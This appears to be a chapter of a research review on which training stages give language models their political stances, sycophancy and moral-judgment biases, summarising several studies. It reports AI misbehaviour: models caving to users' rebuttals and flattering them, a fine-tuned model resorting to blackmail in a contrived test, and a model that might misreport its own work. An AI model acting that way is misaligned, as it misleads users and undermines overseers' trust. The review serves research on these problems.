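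## Experiments on which stage sets a model's expressed values

Murthy and colleagues studied models that had already gone through their developers' post-training. To find out which stage gives a model its values, researchers need to start from base models and control every later stage. Two studies did this for opinions on public issues. Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances through training on public datasets and found that ordinary preference comparisons changed those stances little. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built their own training data for *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* and found that comparisons can change opinions a great deal.

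### Measuring a stance at each checkpoint

Bhatia and colleagues took their questions from PRISM, the dataset of scored conversations, whose participants came from 75 countries. They chose 11 topics on which people's values conflict, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty, and sampled 50 questions on each, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers averaged these probabilities over each topic to get the shares of support, opposition and neutrality. They tracked how much each share changed during a stage of training, and how early in the stage it came close to its highest or lowest value. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with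 92%.

The "neutral" category is broad. It includes a careful account of both sides as well as a refusal to discuss the subject.

### Fine-tuning moved stances early

The researchers fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, on either WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains about 52,000 synthetic tasks with answers by an older OpenAI model.

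Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's answers on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. These shifts are roughly what one would expect from imitation, since GPT-4o classified 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive.

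In a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals, which the researchers attribute to GPT-3.5, the model that wrote the answers. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback, so its refusals probably came partly from earlier preference comparisons. A new model that imitates these answers learns to refuse during fine-tuning, even though some of the human evidence behind the refusals came from comparisons. The stage at which a value appears therefore doesn't always show which kind of evidence produced it.

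The study also left out pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the political stances in training data with those of three model families. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, the stances in the data and those of the models had a correlation of 0.88. Most base models already showed the pattern, and in Olmo 3 it persisted through SFT and DPO.

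This correlation cannot show which stage mattered most, because all the datasets leaned the same way. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in Olmo 3's main pretraining data, by 6.3 to 1 in its fine-tuning data and by 4.5 to 1 in its preference data. But the result means that fine-tuning starts from a model that already has political leanings.

### What ordinary comparisons changed

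Bhatia and colleagues then trained their fine-tuned models on about 61,000 comparisons from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and *simple preference optimization* (SimPO). SimPO needs no reference model. It trains the model until the preferred answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by a fixed margin.

The table shows how much the supportive share changed on three topics after training on UltraFeedback.

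| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Some of these changes were substantial, although the researchers describe them as minimal. SimPO's +0.27 on climate change and PPO's +0.20 are both larger than the +0.15 that fine-tuning on Alpaca produced on immigration. DPO also changed stances more than the table suggests. It lowered the share of neutral answers by 0.10 to 0.13 on each topic, and on immigration and climate change nearly all of that went to opposing answers. Ordinary comparisons still moved stances less than fine-tuning on WildChat did.

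### The value gap

To explain why comparisons had not changed more, Bhatia and colleagues measured the value gap in each pair. They used the distance between the stance probabilities of the preferred answer, $p_w$, and those of the rejected answer, $p_l$:

$$\text{value gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{s}\big(p_w(s)-p_l(s)\big)^2}$$

where $s$ runs over support, neutral and oppose. Suppose one answer about immigration has probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the other has 0, 0.1 and 0.9. The gap is then 1.27, close to the maximum of 1.41. For two mostly neutral answers with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 and of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, it is only 0.07.

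In most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs, the two answers expressed very similar values. They usually differed in length, tone or style, so a model could learn from them how to write a better answer but not which side to take.

This measure does not account for direction. If half of the preferred answers supported immigration and the other half opposed it, every pair could have a wide gap while the dataset had no net effect on the model's position. Small gaps that nearly always favor the same side could add up over thousands of pairs. That might explain some of the larger shifts in the table, but the researchers did not test it.

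### Comparisons that take sides

To test whether a wider gap would make a difference, the researchers had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They made two versions of the dataset, one with the supporting answer always preferred and one with the opposing answer always preferred. The table shows the results for the smallest Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat. Each figure is the change in the share of answers that took the preferred side.

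| Topic and preferred side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate change action, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate change action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty, support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
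| Death penalty, oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

**DPO** greatly changed the model's stances. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it strengthens a stance the fine-tuned model already favors and only partly instills one it doesn't. The immigration figures fit this conclusion, but the abortion figures do not. On abortion, the model started out at least 86% neutral, and DPO made it about 90% supportive or about 90% opposed, depending only on which answers the dataset marked as preferred.

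PPO hardly changed this model's expressed values. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. But the penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because PPO had a large effect on models fine-tuned on Alpaca. When the preferred answers opposed the topic, the share of opposing answers rose by 0.37 on immigration and 0.54 on progressive economic policy. One possible reason is that PPO learns only from answers the model writes, and a model that has learned from WildChat to avoid taking sides rarely writes a one-sided answer for PPO to reward. The Alpaca figures may be unreliable, because the paper prints identical ones for a Llama and a Qwen model, which is probably a copying error.

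**SimPO** had moderate effects in one direction and almost none in the other. The researchers point to its fixed margin, because once a pair reaches that margin, the model has little left to learn from it. However, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. The researchers took these settings from earlier work on each method, so the comparison reflects common practice but cannot show how much of DPO's larger effect comes from its objective.

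The results for racism show a weakness in the stance measure. When the preferred answers opposed racism, DPO raised the share of answers labeled as opposing it by 0.15, but also raised the share labeled "supportive" by 0.18. GPT-4o may have labeled some answers supportive because they treated racism as a serious problem.

### Mixing two groups' opinions in known proportions

Liu and colleagues directly controlled the opinions in the training data. They used multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared three pairs of American groups: Democrats and Republicans, people with and without a college degree (excluding those with only some college), and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

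The researchers used half of the questions for training, each in 25 wordings. They call these questions covered and the other half uncovered. They made eleven versions of each dataset, with the first group's answer in 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%.

They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In SFT, the model imitated the answer assigned to each example. In DPO, every pair contained one answer from each group, and the mixture determined how often each group's answer was preferred. The third method was *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and those that score above the average become more likely. Here, an answer earned a reward if it matched the opinion of a group drawn at random in the chosen proportion.

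Every model went through SFT first. Some stopped there, and others continued with DPO, GRPO or both in either order. Only the last stage used an unbalanced mixture. The researchers then measured agreement with the first group:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model chose the first and the second group's most common answer. When 60% of the fine-tuning examples were Democratic, for instance, one Llama model agreed with Democrats 72% of the time. The mixture was therefore amplified by 12 percentage points.

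The next table shows the amplification averaged over the three models and the three pairs of groups. It leaves out the balanced mixture and the two mixtures that contain only one group's opinions. A model that always sided with the majority would score 25 points.

| Training | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT alone | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |
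| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |

On covered questions, all five kinds of training amplified the majority on average, and only one of the 45 individual results was negative. SFT and the sequences ending in DPO amplified it most, and the sequences ending in GRPO amplified it least. On uncovered questions, models still moved toward the majority, but by less than expected from the mixture, so the scores were negative. Adding five times as many ordinary exam questions to the SFT data did not remove the amplification.

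### Why imitation seems to amplify

The result for SFT is surprising, because the imitation loss should make a model reproduce the proportions in its data. The main reason is probably that Liu and colleagues recorded only the model's most probable answer. A model that has perfectly learned a 60–40 split gives the majority answer a probability of 60%, but this scoring method counts it as choosing that answer every time. Sampling at a temperature near zero has the same effect.

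When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank for all five kinds of training, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. Models trained with DPO were more certain of their answers, so the scoring method mattered less for them. The ranking in the table therefore partly reflects the scoring method. Amplification largely disappeared when models learned to write out their reasoning before choosing.

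A more serious problem is that the models partly learned to favor certain option numbers. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the trend usually reversed, so models trained on more Democratic answers agreed with Democrats less. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, slightly after SFT and much more after most of the other training methods. The experiment is good evidence about how training methods respond to an unbalanced dataset, but weaker evidence that the models acquired a political outlook.

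### Removing a learned leaning

Demonstrations and comparisons differed most clearly when the researchers tried to undo an opinion. They first fine-tuned eleven copies of a Llama model, each on a different mixture of Democratic and Republican answers. The copies' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. The researchers then trained each copy further, again with all eleven mixtures.

A second round of SFT removed the model's political leaning, whatever it had been. All eleven copies agreed equally with the two parties when between 40% and 60% of the new examples were Democratic. DPO on balanced comparisons preserved most of the original leaning. A copy trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican after DPO in which 60% of the preferred answers were Democratic. It became neutral at 70% and leaned Democratic at 80% and above.

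The objectives explain this difference. The imitation loss is lowest when the model matches the new data, so training on balanced examples moves the model toward 50%. DPO instead multiplies the model's starting odds by a power of the judges' odds. In a balanced dataset the judges' odds are 1 to 1, so the multiplier is 1 whatever the power. In the ideal case, a model that starts with odds of 19 to 1 for the Republican answer should therefore end with the same odds.

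GRPO was even less able to reverse an extreme leaning. The copy trained only on Republican answers stayed Republican when only Democratic answers were rewarded, probably because it almost never wrote one. Combining DPO and GRPO generally made leanings even harder to remove. Applying SFT, DPO and GRPO in that order amplified the mixture least but preserved the earlier leaning most, so low amplification does not mean that a model ends up balanced.

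Liu and colleagues also tested how easily a new opinion could be reversed. They took models trained to lean first Republican and then Democratic, and undid half of the parameter changes from the last training stage. On average, 94% of the answers that had matched the Democratic majority went back to the Republican one when DPO had produced the switch, compared with 38% when a second round of SFT had. These averages cover only three and five models, respectively, but they suggest that two models with the same opinions can differ in how easily they return to older ones.

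### Passing a leaning to another model

Developers often train a small "student" model to imitate the answers of a larger "teacher", which is called *distillation*. Liu and colleagues tested whether opinions pass from teacher to student when the training data contain no questions about opinions. For each kind of training and each pair of groups, they chose two Llama teachers with opposite leanings. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, on commonsense reasoning, general knowledge and school mathematics. Three smaller models then learned to imitate the answers.

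Students of the two teachers ended up with slightly different opinions. The teachers' agreement scores differed by an average of 62.8 percentage points on covered questions, while their students' scores differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model. On uncovered questions, the students' scores differed by 1.0 to 3.8 points.

These effects are small. In a separate test, changing only the random seed made trained models' agreement scores vary by about 1 to 8 points, so a difference of this size in a single student would mean little. The evidence for the effects is that the average difference had the expected sign for every benchmark, student model, pair of groups and kind of teacher training.

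The teachers' habits of choosing certain option numbers could explain some of the transfer. The commonsense questions had two numbered options, and the share of answers that were "1" ranged from 13% to 95% across teachers. But the effect also appeared with lettered options and with worked solutions to math problems. Removing opinions from a teacher's answers may therefore not be enough to keep the teacher's leanings out of the student.

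### How the two studies fit together

DPO barely changed the share of supportive responses on immigration and climate change when Bhatia and colleagues used UltraFeedback, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment it amplified opinions about as much as SFT did. The content of the preference pairs can explain most of this difference. Every pair in Liu and colleagues' data contrasted one group's opinion with the other's, so the preferred and rejected answers differed widely in values. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the two answers usually expressed the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs with a wider gap in values, DPO changed their models' stances too.

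A model's expressed opinions often depend less on whether it learns from demonstrations or comparisons than on whether the data favor particular values. A demonstration teaches whatever values it contains, even if the developers chose it for another reason, such as good formatting. A comparison mainly teaches the difference between its two answers. If the answers in each pair express similar values, the model will get most of its values from fine-tuning on demonstrations. This results from the choice of pairs, not from a general weakness of comparisons.

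The choice between demonstrations and comparisons matters more when new data conflict with what a model has already learned. SFT tends to replace the earlier leaning, while DPO adjusts it. A developer who wants to remove an opinion would do better to use balanced demonstrations. If they used comparisons instead, they would need ones that favor the other side.

Both studies used fairly small models. They also always began post-training with SFT, so they cannot show how preference comparisons would affect a base model never trained on demonstrations of an assistant's answers.

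### What opinions leave out about conduct

A model's position on immigration is weak evidence of whether it keeps a confidence or admits a mistake. Even questionnaires about broader values predict a model's choices poorly. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, including security, achievement and benevolence. They then presented the models with 3,000 situations from Reddit, with possible actions that each expressed one of the values. The correlation between the values that models endorsed and the values their choices expressed was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who did a shorter version.

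Each of these correlations rests on only ten values, so the figures are imprecise. A model that chooses an action from a list is also only stating what to do, so it could choose the honest option in every situation and then misreport its own work.

Liu and colleagues found a similar separation. Scores on two of three tests of social bias stayed fairly stable as the mixture of opinions changed. Scores on the third, which asks for decisions about individuals, changed, but in no consistent direction. A model's behavior can also change while its professed values stay the same, as in the earlier experiment with ship dispatchers.

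Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* comes closer to testing conduct and uses much larger models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The tests covered moral dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and cheating on a programming task. The two sets of models behaved very similarly, which the researchers had not expected. They caution that the result may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

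In their follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, the Google DeepMind researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data. The resulting model often resorted to blackmail in a contrived test when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but did so much less often when the answers were those originally used for Olmo 3. Since the prompts were the same, the difference came from the model that wrote the answers.

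The roughly 5% of prompts where either set of answers involved role-play had an outsized effect. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo 3's for the rest was enough to produce the blackmail, and doing the reverse removed it. But deleting these prompts from the Gemini dataset had almost no effect, which suggests that Gemini's other answers also contained the tendency in less obvious forms.

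The researchers note that once a teacher model has learned a behavior, for example through reinforcement learning, passing it on to later models becomes easier. SFT can therefore set a model's behavior even when that behavior first arose from rewards given to an earlier model, much as the refusals in WildChat came from GPT-3.5.

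## At which training stage sycophancy appears

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues argue that models acquire most of their sycophancy through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, before preference optimization. They tested checkpoints from every major stage of training. Researchers usually blame preference optimization, because comparisons can reward agreement with the user.

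### Three model families at every stage

The test required developers who had released both their checkpoints and their training data. Yang and colleagues chose three families:

- *SmolLM3*, which has 3 billion parameters and learned from 11 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025). Its preference stage used a variant of DPO.
- *Olmo 3*, in the 7-billion-parameter version.
- *Tülu 3*, in the 8-billion-parameter version. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe how they built it from the base version of Llama 3.1, whose pretraining text Meta has not released.

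Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The researchers gave each checkpoint three tests, with other language models judging the answers:

- *Caving under rebuttal* (SycEval). The model answers 500 math and 500 medical questions, and a rebuttal then argues for a different answer, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a right answer into a wrong one.
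- *Opinion-matching.* Users describe themselves and their views, then ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of clear answers that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- *Social flattery* (ELEPHANT). The score averages four rates: two for emotional validation, one for indirect language and one for accepting the user's premises.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference-trained | Final |
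|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caving | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Caving | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Caving | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion-matching | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion-matching | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion-matching | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social flattery | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
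| Social flattery | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social flattery | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference optimization raised the score in four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of only 0.3 points.

### What the averages hide

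The change in score at each training stage is better evidence of where the behavior came from than the 92% figure, which includes whatever the base model already did. By the same measure, the Olmo 3 base model's score for caving was 123% of the preference-trained model's.

Three of the four increases under preference optimization occurred in Olmo 3, which became more sycophantic on every test. The fourth and largest was in Tülu 3's opinion-matching score. That score rose by 21.4 points from base to final model, with SFT contributing 12.7 and DPO 7.2. On philosophical questions, SFT added 1.3 points and DPO 13.2.

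Olmo 3's opinion-matching rose by 13.9 points between SFT and the final model. DPO accounted for 2.2 of these points and the last stage of reinforcement learning for the other 11.7. Yang and colleagues don't explain this jump. It shows that a model can acquire a good deal of sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning, but it isn't evidence against preference comparisons.

From base model to SFT, opinion-matching and social flattery rose in every family while caving fell. The fall in caving came entirely from the math questions:

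| Model | Math: base | Math: SFT | Math: preference-trained | Medicine: base | Medicine: SFT | Medicine: preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.6% | 37.0% | 30.7% | 66.1% | 86.0% | 83.5% |
| Olmo 3 | 76.8% | 46.9% | 53.5% | 84.1% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| Tülu 3 | 54.6% | 27.6% | 23.0% | 61.2% | 79.6% | 69.9% |

On medical questions, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 caved much more after SFT, and Olmo 3 slightly more. Preference optimization then made all three cave less on these questions. The contrast may arise because a model can check a rebuttal by redoing a calculation but cannot check a medical claim this way.

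The base models' scores may also be too high. Chat-trained checkpoints received each rebuttal as an ordinary conversation turn. Base models received a transcript in which the line after the rebuttal began with "Revised Answer:", and a different answer is a plausible continuation of that label.

The average for social flattery does not show that DPO moved some measures in opposite directions. One of its datasets contains Reddit posts whose writers the community judged to be in the wrong. In replies to these posts, DPO increased Olmo 3's emotional validation by 13.6 points and its indirect language by 18.1, but reduced its acceptance of the writer's framing by 17.2. The model became gentler but also more likely to question the writer's account. Only the change in emotional validation counts toward the average.

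### Deferring to a claim and giving up an answer

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviors that a single score can mix. A model may defer to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". It may also give up an answer it has already stated when the user objects. SycEval combines the two because it presents half of its rebuttals before the question.

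The researchers tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on multiple-choice questions. They also measured how firmly each model held its answer. Let $a$ be the model's own answer, $x$ the answer the user suggests, $p_0$ the probabilities without the suggestion and $p$ the probabilities with it. Then

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap} - \log\frac{p(a)}{p(x)}$$

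The suggestion can change the model's answer to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 30%, a log-probability gap of 0.69. After post-training, the probabilities are 95% and 1%, a gap of 4.55. The same push of 2 would change the base model's answer but not the post-trained model's.

Post-training made the gap between the models' first and second choices about two to twenty times as large, usually with only a small change in accuracy. A model can therefore change its answer less often after fine-tuning even if it gives the user's opinion as much weight as before. The larger gap also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

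Every base model already deferred to claims. A professor's claim had slightly more effect on base models than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Much of the effect came from naming an option at all, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

The tendency to give up a stated answer followed a different pattern. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave up its answers most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the rate rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage.

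A difference in the objections used may explain why these results seem to conflict with the high caving scores that Yang and colleagues found in base models. SycEval's rebuttals always name an alternative answer. When Yao and colleagues named one too, the Llama 3.1 base model switched to it about half the time, close to its 59% on SycEval. Together, the results suggest that models learn during pretraining to weigh a claim in the text, and during SFT to back down when a user objects without naming another answer. Yao and colleagues tested only single-letter answers and mostly models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so a model that writes out its reasoning may behave differently.

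### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which data had made the models sycophantic. They took 450 questions $q$ from the opinion-matching test and gave each model both possible answers, $c_+$, which agreed with the user, and $c_-$, which did not. The average difference in the model's internal activity, $h$, is the *sycophancy direction*:

$$v = \text{average of}\;\big[h(q,c_+) - h(q,c_-)\big]$$

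To test whether the direction affects behavior, the researchers added it to the models' activity while the models answered 20 new prompts. In one, a teacher wants to hear that blood is blue inside the body. A judge scored sycophancy from 0 to 100. The score rose from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 in Olmo 3.

The researchers then ran samples of the training data through the finished models. An example scored high if the model's average activity while processing it pointed further along $v$ than for a typical training example. Fine-tuning and preference data had similar average scores in SmolLM3. Preference data scored higher in Olmo 3, and fine-tuning data scored higher in Tülu 3. But counting repetitions, fine-tuning used 43 times as many examples as preference training in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in Olmo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu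 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were fine-tuning datasets.

The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They did not retrain a model without the high-scoring datasets to see whether it became less sycophantic. The scores also may not measure sycophancy. Tülu 3's highest-scoring dataset contains grade-school math problems, such as how much Mr. Johnson will spend taking his three children to the pool. The researchers noticed that high-scoring texts often contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly reflect a pleasant tone. Adding a lot of the direction also made models answer "Agree" when the user would have preferred them to disagree.

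Counting examples may also understate the effect of comparisons. In all three families, the preferred answers scored slightly higher on average than the rejected ones, and these differences can add up over many pairs.

### Retraining with different comparisons

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues did retrain models, which makes their evidence about causes stronger. They used 1,000 exam questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways without suggesting another answer. Olmo 3 gave up its answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, while Tülu 3's rate fell slightly between those stages. Both rates moved in the same direction as in Yang and colleagues' caving test, but Olmo 3's increase was 20 percentage points, compared with 3.3 in that test.

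The researchers traced most of Olmo 3's increase to one half of its comparisons. In these pairs, the preferred answer always came from the large model Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and nobody judged the answers themselves. *Olmo 3* reports that its reasoning model got worse when it imitated the large model's answers, but improved at math and code when it learned to prefer them to the small model's. However, Qwen3-32B also caved 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

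The model caved 35% of the time after DPO on these pairs alone, and 0.6% of the time when the labels were reversed so that the small model's answers were always preferred. The reward that best fits the original labels is the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to an answer, like the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Training on this reward favors whatever distinguishes the large model from the small one, including habits that never appear in the training answers. Across 15 models trained on different pairs, the log of the ratio of the two source models' caving rates accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained model caved.

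The comparisons did not favor agreement with the user. A judging model found it in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. Preference optimization can therefore make a model more sycophantic even when no person or judging model has preferred agreement.

When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate the preferred answers alone, caving rose by less than half as much as it did under DPO. Tülu 3's original comparisons had reduced caving slightly, but its caving rate more than doubled when the researchers replaced them with pairs of answers from the two Qwen models. The effect of preference optimization thus depends heavily on which models supply the answers, and three model families are too few to show what its usual effect is.

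### Who wrote the answers and who judged them

As the refusals in WildChat showed, the stage at which a behavior appears does not settle whose judgment it came from. The documentation of the training data shows that other language models wrote many of the demonstrations and supplied or judged the comparisons:

| Model | Demonstrations for fine-tuning | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Partly written by Qwen3-32B | Tülu 3's comparisons, plus pairs named after Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B |
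| Olmo 3 | Include conversations with ChatGPT and several of Tülu 3's synthetic datasets | The fixed rule described above, GPT-4.1's judgments and some synthetic conversations |
| Tülu 3 | At least 46% written by GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judged by a GPT model |

The 46% is the share of examples (434,919 of 939,344) in datasets that Lambert and colleagues attribute to one of these models. The true share is probably higher, because other datasets of code and math also contain synthetic answers. The share matters most in general conversation, where a model is likely to learn how to behave toward users. GPT-4 wrote 100,000 of the 116,872 answers in that category, or 86%. Volunteers, paid writers and the researchers wrote the rest.

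The information on SmolLM3 is less complete. Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine learning tools, reports that Hugging Face used Qwen3-32B to fill gaps in the reasoning part of the fine-tuning data. "Qwen3-32B" also appears in the titles of 5 of the 22 fine-tuning datasets that Yang and colleagues scored.

As far as the documentation shows, people made none of the comparisons in these three pipelines, so the checkpoint results do not test whether training on human comparisons makes a model sycophantic.

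Human approval may instead have influenced the models through the demonstrations. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human feedback. If that training taught GPT-4 to flatter users, new models could learn to do the same by imitating GPT-4's answers during SFT.

The results on personal advice fit this possibility. People expressed emotional validation in 19% of their replies to requests for advice, the base models in 37% to 47% of their coherent replies, and the SFT checkpoints in 65% to 84% of all replies. Imitating ordinary people's advice would not explain rates that high. But the warmth may not come from human approval of an earlier model, since a person hired to write as a helpful assistant might also be more reassuring than a stranger on a forum.

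Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. As a first check, they scored 1,000 pairs of Reddit replies that people had written and voted on. The preferred reply scored higher on the sycophancy direction in about 52% of pairs, which suggests that these votes barely favor sycophancy. However, most voters were not the people asking for advice, and the check depends on the same questionable direction. A better test would be to fine-tune two copies of a base model on the same prompts, one with answers written by people and the other with GPT-4's answers, and then train both on human comparisons.

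### Developers' responsibility

Sycophancy is usually explained by people's preference for flattery. Yang and colleagues object partly because this explanation blames users, making sycophancy look like a consequence of human weakness. Developers' choices matter more if sycophancy comes largely from pretraining and fine-tuning data. The researchers add that developers tend to gain from the engagement sycophantic models produce, while users bear most of the harm.

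There is a case for holding developers responsible wherever the approval came from, because they chose the models that wrote the demonstrations and decided how to construct the comparisons. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, models caved 35% of the time with one labeling of the answers and almost never when the labels on the same answers were reversed. Even where people prefer flattery, a developer decides whether to train on that preference. The evidence that human preferences play a minor role is weaker, because the models that wrote the demonstrations had learned from such preferences.

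Yang and colleagues recommend that developers address sycophancy at every stage, starting with data selection. Removing bad examples may not be enough. Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 of the most suspicious comparisons with little effect, and found that about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full increase in caving. They suggest using models with similar rates of sycophancy to write the preferred and rejected answers, which requires measuring those rates first.

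## Errors and prejudices in moral judgment, stage by stage

A model could learn other failings from people besides sycophancy. People tend to judge someone more harshly for causing harm than for allowing equal harm by doing nothing, which psychologists call *omission bias*. Many people also hold prejudices that they would deny. Human text contains both failings, and later training could reduce them, hide them or make them worse.

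### A preference for inaction and for the word "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people in three studies and looked for the source of the differences in a fourth. The first study used 22 realistic dilemmas and a representative US sample of 285 people. Nine dilemmas, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good. The other 13 set the best overall outcome against a moral rule, as in assisted dying. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1.

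In the first group, the models were more altruistic than people, and in the second they favored inaction more strongly than people did. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in an unpleasant job that helps many people. Their extra altruism may therefore be largely a preference for inaction.

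The second study, with 474 people, replicated the preference for inaction and found another bias. Most models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, so their advice could flip with the wording. The two biases are easy to confuse. Suppose someone has read a partner's messages and asks whether to confess:

| Situation | Question | What "no" advises |
|---|---|---|
| The partner won't find out unless the writer speaks | "Should I tell my partner?" | Silence, by doing nothing |
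| The same | "Should I keep it from my partner?" | Confession, by acting |
| An email with a confession will go out tonight | "Should I cancel the email?" | Confession, by doing nothing |
| The same | "Should I let the email go out?" | Silence, by acting |

A model with only an omission bias would answer "no", "yes", "no", "yes", while one with only a *yes–no bias* would answer "no" all four times.

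The third study compared the models with 491 people and found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. 404 Media reports that the yes–no bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 across the four models.

### What newer tests add

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, you and a friend find an injured deer. In the first version, your friend will euthanize it only if you ask. In the second, your friend will euthanize it unless you intervene. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and "Will you stop your friend?" has chosen inaction twice, although the deer is left alive in the first version and euthanized in the second.

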